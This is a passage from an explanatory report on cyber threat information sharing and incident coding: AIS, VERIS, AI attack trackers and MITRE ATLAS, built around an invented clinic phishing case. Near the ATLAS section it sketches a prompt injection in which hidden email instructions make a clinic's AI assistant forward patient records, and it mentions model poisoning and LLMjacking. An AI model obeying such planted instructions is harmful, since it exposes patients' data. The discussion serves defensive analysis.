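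Both formats can carry labels from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets how far recipients may pass information on. A British government agency devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Under the current version, TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only. TLP:AMBER allows them to share it with those who need to know in their organisation and its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The US Treasury uses the labels to choose the audience for an indicator, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven parts of the federal government.

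TLP depends on trust, because a label can't stop anyone from forwarding a file. It is still useful to a provider that wants to warn the clinic about a suspicious account without making the warning public.

### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

DHS launched AIS in March 2016. To join, an organisation signs an agreement and connects to the TAXII server. It can then send indicators, which AIS distributes to other participants in near real time. Software checks submissions for personal information and refers possible cases to a human reviewer. CISA hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it.

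| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | almost 180,000 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

These numbers come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 indicator count, which is from the 2020 audit. The early counts may be inaccurate. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not verify the figures for 2019 and 2020, partly because CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff.

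In 2021 the number of participants halved, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022 the number of participants fell by a tenth and the number of indicators by 92%. The two fell at such different rates because so few participants contributed indicators that one large contributor could determine the total. In its 2020 audit, DHS OIG found that only 2 of 188 participants had shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018.

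Sharing through AIS collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped contributing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 audit, quotes the reason as "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from the agency's own system to AIS. The auditors did not name the agency.

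The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and shared its customers' data. According to DHS OIG, it supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests that most of the 10.3 million total are the same indicators counted twice. Without this participant, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

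The reasons so many participants left are less clear. The 2024 audit attributed the decline to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA had also paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research. But the pause can't explain the largest fall, which came in 2021. Poor outreach may explain why CISA didn't replace the participants who left. The later drop from 135 to 88 may be related to the retirement of the old version of AIS in May 2023, since participants needed newer software to stay connected, though the audit doesn't make that link.

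(The decline in direct connections also overstates the loss of reach. Some federal agencies receive AIS data through another CISA service, and private organisations can get it through commercial products or their industry's sharing group.)

For its 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators, and 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. A defender can't tell from an address alone why it is suspicious or whether the attacker still uses it. Two years later, DHS OIG heard the same complaint, along with reports of harmless addresses and files among the indicators. A hospital that automatically blocks a harmless address may cut itself off from a supplier.

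CISA had put little into the programme. In 2017 and 2018 it had no dedicated AIS staff, and the share of her time that the manager spent on AIS fell from 50% to 20%. The 2024 audit could not establish what AIS cost because CISA had not kept the records. Officials later said it cost an average of $1 million a month to run.

In the 2022 upgrade, CISA added a useful score that shows whether it could corroborate an indicator from other sources, and participants can filter by it. Users told CISA that the volume of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their sector, which the score doesn't solve. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called AIS useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors asked for their views responded, so satisfied ones may be over-represented.

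### What researchers found in the shared data

Studies of other sources suggest that some of AIS's problems are more general and can't be explained only by how the program was run.

Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX objects from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. More than 90% of the data consisted of malware signatures and web addresses. The more detailed parts of the format were largely empty or unreliable. Only 0.09% of Indicators included a rule that security software could use to detect an attack, and 19% of the Threat Actor data was incorrect. Over half of the Indicators described the threat in ordinary prose, even though STIX is meant to be machine-readable.

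Speed depended on the kind of data. About 72% of web addresses appeared in the STIX sources on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links for signs of malware. Malware signatures arrived considerably later, and the researchers cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. STIX data also tended to arrive two to four days after public reports of an incident, by which time an agent as fast as the one in the Argentine case would already have got in.

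The suppliers shared an average of 2,063 unique objects a day. Jin and colleagues compare this with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that the AV-TEST Institute registers daily. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because many of those programs are minor variants for which defenders don't need separate objects. The study also covers only public sources, and organisations may well keep their best data for closed groups or paying customers.

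Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI*, studied what customers of paid threat intelligence get. Licences normally prevent outsiders from studying this data, but one of the researchers took an internship at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. Vendors at this level charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The team compared 420,173 indicators that accompanied the two vendors' reports between 2013 and 2018.

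The main test covered 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track. The vendors used different names for them, so the researchers first matched the names using a public list. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of an attacker's indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator, and these reached the second vendor about a month after the first. Across the two full feeds, the overlap was at most 13%, according to *Commercial threat intelligence*, a summary of the work.

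The indicators could be correct despite the low overlap, since each vendor may have seen different victims and some of the name matches could be mistaken. But if two vendors watching the same group find almost entirely different traces, each is probably missing a great deal. The true overlap may be even lower, because the researchers chose generous settings, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) compared a broad range of public and commercial feeds and also found significant limits on coverage and accuracy.

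Sharing has worked better when a group had a narrow subject and motivated members. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a large community that exchanged data about attacks during the pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems already had 58.4% of the website names on the coalition's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so about three quarters of the entries on the coalition's own subject were new to those systems.

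### Why organisations take more than they give

An AIS participant receives the same feed whether or not it contributes. Contributing takes staff time and mostly benefits others, so it is rational to let someone else do it. Economists call this free-riding, and if everyone does it, there is nothing to share. AIS is a clear example, with 2 contributors among 188 participants.

The burden is heaviest for small organisations. In its 2022 audit, DHS OIG noted that smaller agencies and companies could email a report but lacked the staff and tools to convert it into the format AIS requires. The clinic would almost certainly have the same problem. Some large agencies hold back because they want to share only within the federal government or their own sector, and others because they are wary of recipients abroad.

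Companies also worry that sharing an indicator from inside their network will suggest that they were attacked, perhaps successfully, which could upset customers or attract a lawsuit. AIS reduces the risk to reputation by hiding the sender's identity, but this also removes some of the context that recipients complain is missing.

Security vendors sell threat data, and Jesus, Bains and Chang point out in *Sharing Is Caring* that the firms producing most feeds have a commercial interest in not sharing their findings publicly, at least not quickly enough to stop an attack. Vendors also have a respectable reason for secrecy. They vet their customers partly to stop attackers from subscribing and learning that they have been detected.

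Buyers don't put much pressure on vendors to do better. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat data, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Most judged the data informally. They cared less about how many attacks a feed missed than about how much of their analysts' time it used, and preferred small, well-chosen feeds to large, noisy ones. The sample is too small to represent the market, but the findings fit the complaints about AIS.

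It's also hard to reward good contributors. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) describes the basic difficulty, which is that a recipient who could judge an indicator's value in advance would already have the information. Counting contributions is easy but encourages people to submit in bulk. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes scoring indicators on whether they are correct, relevant to the community, useful for recognising attacks and different from what members already have. On the last criterion, Jin and colleagues found that 37.89% of the objects from one supplier were duplicates.

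An AI provider has a weaker reason to contribute than most participants. A bank that shares an indicator can hope another bank will return the favour. The provider in the clinic example would be helping clinics, which can't do much for it in return except confirm that the email led to a breach. AI companies that share with each other are closer to the banks' situation, since the same attacker may try several models.

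### The 2015 Act

Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015. The Act makes sharing voluntary and protects private organisations from liability when they share threat data under its procedures. It also shields such sharing from antitrust claims, exempts the data from public disclosure requests, and restricts regulators from using it against the supplying company's lawful activities. In return, organisations must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat.

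The Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator appears broad enough to cover much of what an AI provider sees. IC OIG's summary of it includes methods of causing users to unwittingly help defeat security controls, which describes the email to the clerk well. The rest of the attacker's account history is less straightforward, because conversations with an AI agent can contain other people's personal details, and somebody at the provider would have to decide which of those details relate to the attack.

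The protections have become hard to rely on. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, and by late November 2026 it had lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). As of 5 December 2026 it is in force, but only until 11 December, under a temporary funding measure. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035.

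Long-term renewal is stalled mainly in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse could discourage companies from sharing. Data that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection. CISA told the auditors in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS if the Act expired, though its officials expected the service to receive fewer indicators.

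## VERIS and public trackers: coding whole incidents so that they can be counted

ATT&CK and STIX help defenders recognise and block attacks, but they are not much use to a health ministry that wants to know how many clinics lost patient records last year, and how. To produce such counts, someone has to describe each incident as a whole, in the same terms every time. VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) provides those terms. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, developed it in 2010 to combine data from many organisations in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, as *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* explains.

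### The four As

A VERIS record has four main parts. The actor is the outsider, insider or business partner who caused the incident. The action is what they did, which VERIS sorts into seven categories: malware, hacking, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse of legitimate access, physical, error and environmental. The asset is what they affected, such as a server, a laptop or a person. The attribute is the kind of damage, either a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most categories have narrower values called varieties, such as phishing under social.

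VERIS covers incidents with no attacker, such as a misconfigured server or a flood, while ATT&CK covers only what adversaries do. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped VERIS to ATT&CK, it left out VERIS's categories for errors, physical actions and environmental events, along with everything about assets. Where the two overlap, VERIS is often coarser. For example, the Center links VERIS's single value for stolen credentials to techniques as different as forging the tickets that identify users on a company network and taking over social media accounts.

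VERIS also records little about how the parts of an incident are related. *VERIS Overview* warns that a record listing an outsider, malware and a server shows only that all three were involved at some point, not that the outsider put the malware on the server. Verizon is considering adding the order of events to the schema in version 2.0.

The clinic attack would produce a record with these main values:

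| Part | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | External, with variety and motive unknown | The login from the rented server |
| Action | Social: phishing, by email | The email to the clerk |
| Action | Hacking: use of stolen credentials | The login on 4 March |
| Asset | Person (the clerk) | The email to the clerk |
| Asset | Server, assuming one held the records | The clinic's log |
| Attribute | Confidentiality: 40,000 patient records disclosed | The clinic's log |

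The record is based only on the clinic's evidence, so it does not include the AI agent. VERIS also has a section, the value chain, for what an attacker acquires before the attack. An analyst who also had the provider's records could probably enter the agent there.

The agent could still affect the coding. Verizon uses "phishing" for a message that works without a live exchange, and "pretexting" when the attacker persuades the victim in a conversation. If the agent had exchanged several emails with the clerk, the action would arguably be pretexting. AI makes such conversations easier to carry out, so it could increase the pretexting figures without AI appearing in any record.

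A small organisation can use VERIS to record an incident it knows little about. According to *Getting Started with VERIS*, a valid record can have "Unknown" for all four As. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), part of the Australian state's guidance on reporting incidents, also lets agencies select "unknown" for the asset.

### What Verizon counted in 2026

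Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which someone unauthorised is confirmed to have received data. *Topic Specific Guidance* illustrates the difference with a lost laptop that holds 16 people's unencrypted details. The analyst codes the disclosure as "Potentially" until there is evidence, such as fraud, that someone has obtained the data.

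Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, including more than 22,000 breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data. Some used VERIS themselves, and Verizon converted the records of others. To exclude nearly empty records, Verizon requires at least one known category of action and, for most incidents that are not confirmed breaches, at least seven coded details.

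Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves it out of its percentages. This is reasonable, but the remaining records may not be typical. The ranking of specific asset types, for example, is based on 9,723 breaches, fewer than half the total. If Verizon added a field for attackers' use of AI, most victims would have to enter "unknown", and the percentage would come from the few cases where somebody had found out whether the attackers used it.

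As with ATT&CK's revisions, a change in Verizon's coding rules can distort a trend. In the 2025 report, network devices such as routers and firewalls were among the affected assets in 0.3% of breaches. Verizon then changed how it codes remote access through such devices, which raised the 2025 figure to 1.5%. The 2026 figure is 5%. Anyone comparing the two reports would see an increase of about 17-fold, but under the new rule the increase is a little over threefold.

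For evidence on AI, Verizon used Anthropic's data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic coded their behaviour with ATT&CK, and Verizon compared the results with its breach data without linking individual users to breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques these users sought AI help with for getting into systems. In Verizon's breach data, however, phishing's share of entry methods has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in that data. That may be right, but phishing's share would also stay flat if phishing and other attacks increased at the same rate.

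The report's most quoted figures need similar care. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, was present in 48% of breaches. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that this doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure covers attacks that succeeded, were noticed, met Verizon's criteria and reached a contributor. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns this year, and acknowledges that ransomware may be over-represented.

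### Why coders disagree, and how to measure it

Verizon told eWeek that converting a news story or an investigator's notes into codes is hard to automate fully, because an analyst has to read the account and decide what kind of action it describes.

Some disagreement between coders comes from the incidents themselves. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in that public collection of harms involving AI. It found that some patterns of incident are inherently ambiguous, and that uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) puts more weight on differences in coders' experience and understanding, and recommends regular audits. Clearer rules and training should help with those differences, but coders also need a way to record that they don't know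 a fact when no source contains it.

Coders must also agree on what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident. A language model grouped records from several databases, with instructions to keep doubtful cases apart. This makes it less likely that an incident is lost by being merged with another, but it leaves some duplicates, which somewhat inflate the count.

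The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two coders give the same answer. This can be flattering, because two people who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts read the same 100 reports and decide whether AI carried out part of each attack itself:

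| | Analyst B: yes | Analyst B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Analyst A: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 reports, so observed agreement is 0.85. Analyst A says yes 25% of the time and Analyst B 20%. By chance, both would say yes in 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of cases and no in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

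The lower figure is a fairer description, because both analysts said yes to only 15 of the 30 reports that got a yes from either. If they had agreed on 40 yeses and 45 noes, with the same 15 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.85 but kappa would be 0.70. This makes kappa scores hard to compare between sets of incidents with different proportions of yeses. A high kappa also doesn't mean that the analysts are right, since two people who trust the same exaggerated press release can agree perfectly.

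### A language model as the coder

Human coding is slow, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an LLM instead. The company Arcola AI built and runs the software, which reads reports in the AI Incident Database and rates the harm from each incident. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

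"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so this rating can mean either that the harm was small or that the source didn't mention it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses the tracker's data, treats the levels as ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An "average severity" would therefore be hard to interpret.

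The makers say that the LLM agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. They give no kappa or other figure, and describe the supporting article as forthcoming. How reassuring the claim is depends on how closely experts agree on severity. The LLM could also still be a weaker coder than either expert, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks, so a typical expert would usually agree with it more than with another single expert.

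An LLM that misreads one kind of incident may also do so hundreds of times, whereas the mistakes of several human coders may partly cancel out. The makers spot-check the classifications and correct the errors they find, but they expect some to remain and advise readers to treat trends as indicative.

One of those trends is that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker. These systems may well cause a large share of the harm, but their misuse may also be reported more often because it is easier to notice. A victim can recognise a cloned voice and a journalist can describe it, whereas most victims never see the AI-written code inside a malicious program.

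### Miessler's tracker and its evidence grades

The security writer Daniel Miessler has built a tracker specifically for AI-enabled attacks. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, gives the reason as wanting to know how much attackers really use AI, and with which tools. As of 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 incidents since January 2023. Each is an operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described publicly, and in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. Miessler gives each one of three evidence grades:

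| Grade | Incidents | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls an LLM |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that an LLM appears to have written |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from a single secondary source or based on the attacker's own claim |

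The grade depends heavily on who publishes. If the AI provider described the clinic attack from its own records, the incident would be graded "confirmed". If only a security company wrote about it, after concluding that an LLM wrote the recovered email, the grade would probably be "strong". If a newspaper reported only that the clinic had suspicions, the grade would be "suspected". If nobody published anything, the incident would not be on the list.

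A separate scale records how much of the attack the AI carried out. The AI assisted a human in 197 incidents, was semi-autonomous in 67, and acted on its own in 25. The clinic attack would count as assisted, however strong the evidence that AI was used. Separating the scales is sensible because proof that an attacker used AI doesn't show that the AI did most of the work. But the evidence grade covers only whether the attacker used AI, so even in a confirmed incident, the rating of how much the AI did can be poorly supported.

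For 201 of the 289 incidents, the tracker has only one independent publisher. Another 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through an incident database. When there is a single publisher, nobody else has publicly checked the account. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad source, since the provider may be the only party that saw the prompts.

The tracker also has a wide scope, covering romance scams and fraudulent video calls with faked faces as well as break-ins. It lists several cases of "LLMjacking", in which intruders steal access to hosted models. By the definitions used here, these are attacks on AI systems, and they count as AI-enabled only if the intruders also used AI to carry them out. Anyone who wants to count AI-enabled intrusions would have to filter the list.

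### What the rising count can show

The tracker has 5 incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 figure. These numbers are good evidence that publishers are describing many more such attacks than before, but Miessler warns that they are counts of published reports, not of actual attacks.

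*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how widely people use the technology, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Suppose there were 1,000 AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and publishers described 8% of them, giving a count of 80. A count of 177 in 2026 could mean either about 2,200 attacks with the same 8% published, or another 1,000 attacks with 17.7% published.

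The share of incidents that gets published has probably changed, though it is hard to say by how much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI adds incidents to databases built from news reports, but that journalists may lose interest in individual cases as AI becomes routine. The number of incidents that AI companies disclose also depends on how much they invest in detection. Eight of the tracker's 27 incidents for 2024 concern groups that used ChatGPT, five dated to February and three to October, so one provider's decision to publish can noticeably change a small annual total.

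Counts for recent months are likely to be incomplete too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that AI incidents can enter the record days to months after they happen, and proposes estimating the typical delay to correct for it. The 2026 total may therefore keep growing well into 2027.

Shares within the tracker are somewhat more informative than totals, because a general increase in reporting would affect all kinds of attack. The AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). Reporting habits would have to change a lot to produce this rise without a real change in the attacks. However, an attack run by an AI agent is more newsworthy than one in which AI played a minor role, such as correcting spelling, so 45% is probably too high for AI-enabled attacks as a whole.

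To turn the count into a rate, one would need a denominator, and which one depends on the question:

| Question | Missing denominator | Why it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| What share of cyberattacks involve AI? | All attacks that investigators checked for AI use | Investigators seldom publish that they looked for AI and found none |
| How often do AI-enabled attacks succeed? | All attempts, including failures | Defenders often block attempts without investigating or publishing them |
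| How likely is a clinic to suffer one? | All clinics whose incidents would reach the tracker | Nobody knows how many incidents the tracker's sources miss, or where |
| How often do people misuse AI models for attacks? | All use of the models over the same period | Providers hold the figures for their own services, and nobody has them for open models that people run themselves |

Verizon's 22,000 breaches can't supply the missing data because Verizon counts only confirmed breaches at organisations, while Miessler also includes failed attempts and fraud against individuals. The two also cover different periods and draw on different sources.

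Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Using their software, they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, but estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because some entries described many cases.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the population, the exposure, the harmful event and the period before counting anything. For the clinic, the question might be how many clinics that use email lose patient records each year after an employee answers an AI-written message. Analysts would then estimate exposure and harm separately, from partial sources or expert judgement if necessary. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate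 and reporting the trend as unclassifiable. The clinic trend would probably be unclassifiable for now, because most clinics cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

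## MITRE ATLAS and voluntary sharing of attacks on AI systems

MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which it keeps separate from ATT&CK. Such attacks include the LLMjacking cases on Miessler's tracker. MITRE also runs a programme that lets organisations report attacks on AI systems in confidence. Both matter for AI-enabled attacks because the companies whose models are attacked often also hold the records of how attackers use those models.

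### A second catalogue on ATT&CK's pattern

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft, MITRE and other organisations published in October 2020. The matrix copied ATT&CK's layout, with tactics as column headings and techniques listed beneath them, and ATLAS still uses that layout.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) catalogue has 16 tactics in version 2026.07 of its data file. Fourteen link to an ATT&CK tactic but adapt it to AI. Persistence, for example, means keeping a foothold in a system, and in ATLAS an attacker can do that by leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. The other two have no ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, such as through a public service or a product built on it. AI Attack Staging covers preparations, such as training a stand-in for the target model and testing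 attacks on it.

ATLAS had twelve tactics by January 2022. MITRE has since added four more, all from ATT&CK, most recently Lateral Movement in October 2025. Attacks on AI systems may increasingly resemble ordinary intrusions, or MITRE may just have filled gaps in ATLAS.

ShadowRay, one of ATLAS's case studies, was close to an ordinary break-in, because the attackers didn't need to manipulate a model. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing authorisation check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads. Security scans did not cover the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. The attackers could steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. The estimated cost in hijacked machines and computing time was almost $1 billion.

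MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, while ATT&CK changes about every six months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of that work focused on AI agents and LLMs. Frequent releases suit a fast-moving subject, but they give users more versions to keep track of.

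The two catalogues can also become inconsistent. Colter and colleagues promised that ATLAS would update whenever ATT&CK did. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic and gave its number, TA0005, to a narrower tactic called Stealth. ATLAS 2026.07 still links its own Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005, so the link now leads to Stealth.

ATLAS records attackers' own use of AI only incidentally. Cunningham and Dotter describe its scope as attacks "targeting AI-enabled systems", and its tactic definitions reflect this. Initial Access means getting into an AI system, and Defense Evasion means avoiding security software that uses AI. An attacker who uses an AI agent to break into an ordinary company network may do neither. Some of MITRE's case studies include offensive use of AI, according to a 2024 comparison of incident collections, but these two tactics would not help an analyst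 describe it.

The invented clinic attack is mostly outside ATLAS because the clinic had no AI system to attack. Suppose instead that the clinic used an AI assistant to sort the clerk's email, and the attacker hid instructions in a message that made the assistant forward patient records. That would be prompt injection, which ATLAS covers. If the attacker also used an agent to write the message, ATT&CK's code for obtaining AI tools would be the better place to record that.

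### What the maturity labels mean

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown the technique can work. "Demonstrated" means someone, such as a team of professional testers, has made it work against a realistic AI system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can filter the catalogue by label, which is an improvement on ATT&CK, which has no such labels.

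A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting public models, data and related software, is labeled Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is labeled only Demonstrated. A company that reads only the main entry could easily overestimate the evidence that attackers collect datasets.

A low label can also reflect missing evidence. One sub-technique, reading academic journals and conference papers to learn about a target's AI, is labeled only Feasible. Attackers can obviously read journals, but doing so leaves little trace for investigators. Even a Realized label doesn't show how often attackers use a technique, or whether they used it in the case at hand.

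### How AI Incident Sharing works

MITRE opened the website for its AI Incident Sharing initiative in September 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE (2024) accepts accidents involving AI systems as well as attacks on them. Colter and colleagues consider four kinds of information especially useful: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. They based the structure of incident reports on STIX 2.1, so recipients should be able to process them with software they already have.

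MITRE anonymises the reports, removes sensitive material and distributes the technical content to a community of trusted organisations. Its announcement doesn't specify which details MITRE removes. Even without a company name, the name of a rare model or the date of a known outage could identify the victim.

When someone submits a report, MITRE considers their organisation for membership of the trusted community, whose members receive other organisations' anonymised reports. This gives newcomers a reason to contribute that Automated Indicator Sharing lacked. The incentive is weaker after admission, because the announcement mentions no duty to keep contributing, so a member could apparently submit one report and then only read those of others.

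Neither the launch announcement nor Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 review gives the number of incidents submitted or of organisations receiving data. The growing number of ATLAS case studies can't be used to estimate these figures, because MITRE also bases case studies on testing exercises and public sources. Both documents list the companies that worked on the wider project, which include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three could still submit reports, but companies that use and protect AI systems contributed more to the programme's design than those that develop the leading models.

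### The case for a separate taxonomy

In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue that attacks on AI systems need their own reporting taxonomy, and propose one that calls for more detail than MITRE's. The team includes researchers from IBM, the Swiss university EPFL and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

They object to existing security records, such as CVE entries, partly because of secrecy. An attack's success can depend on the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training), which the model's owner may want to keep secret. CVE entries also catalogue flaws rather than attacks. Researchers already know many ways to attack AI models but often don't know whether anyone has used them in practice, so a report on the attack itself would be more informative. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly argues in Muncaster (2026),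 *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that when an agent uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish.

General databases of AI incidents have a different weakness in that they mix attacks with other kinds of harm. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections as of June 2024, ranging from 4 entries to more than 1,000. They judged that only one, with 32 incidents, focused on the security of AI. Most of the nine relied on research papers and news reports, which seldom contain the technical detail an analyst would want.

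To design the taxonomy, the researchers asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain. They combined the answers with fields from existing databases and from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Four of the researchers refined the draft, and three tested it by coding incidents from existing databases. They then asked the original experts and some new ones for comments, which led to no significant changes.

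The result has 30 fields:

| Part | Fields | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 4 | Incident number, reporter, organisation, date |
| Targeted AI system | 11 | Model type, version and specification; life-cycle stage; physical or digital setting; intended and actual use; origin of the data, weights and code; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) |
| Incident | 9 | Whether the attack really happened or came from testing; root cause; malicious intent; attack type; target; hardware; who had access; security measures; fail-safe measures |
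| Implications | 4 | Laws broken, harm, effect on the AI system's security, whether other systems are at risk |
| Appendix | 2 | Links to related incidents, comments |

There is little evidence that people can apply these fields consistently. Bieringer and colleagues describe their coding as consistent overall but give no kappa or other measure of agreement. The coders had helped design the scheme but still disagreed about harm, which two of them knew much less about than the third, and about whether an incident could affect other systems. Outsiders would probably disagree more. Some fields also have little support from the interviews. For example, only one expert suggested recording the hardware, and only one suggested the system prompt.

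The paper's definitions need work too. The main one counts an event as an AI security incident if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. But a definition in the appendix excludes events that affect the AI system without affecting the model inside it. To the extent that the ShadowRay attackers only stole computing time, their attack would count under the main definition but be excluded by the one in the appendix. The main definition also covers *potential* effects, so it includes weaknesses that testers found before any attack. The paper acknowledges that this may have to be tightened later.

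Bieringer and colleagues explicitly exclude offensive AI, the use of AI to carry out attacks, because they consider it separate from AI security incidents. This is defensible, since most of the fields describe a model that someone attacked. In the clinic example, the provider could enter its agent's name and version but would have nothing to enter for the effect on the agent's security, because the agent did what its user asked.

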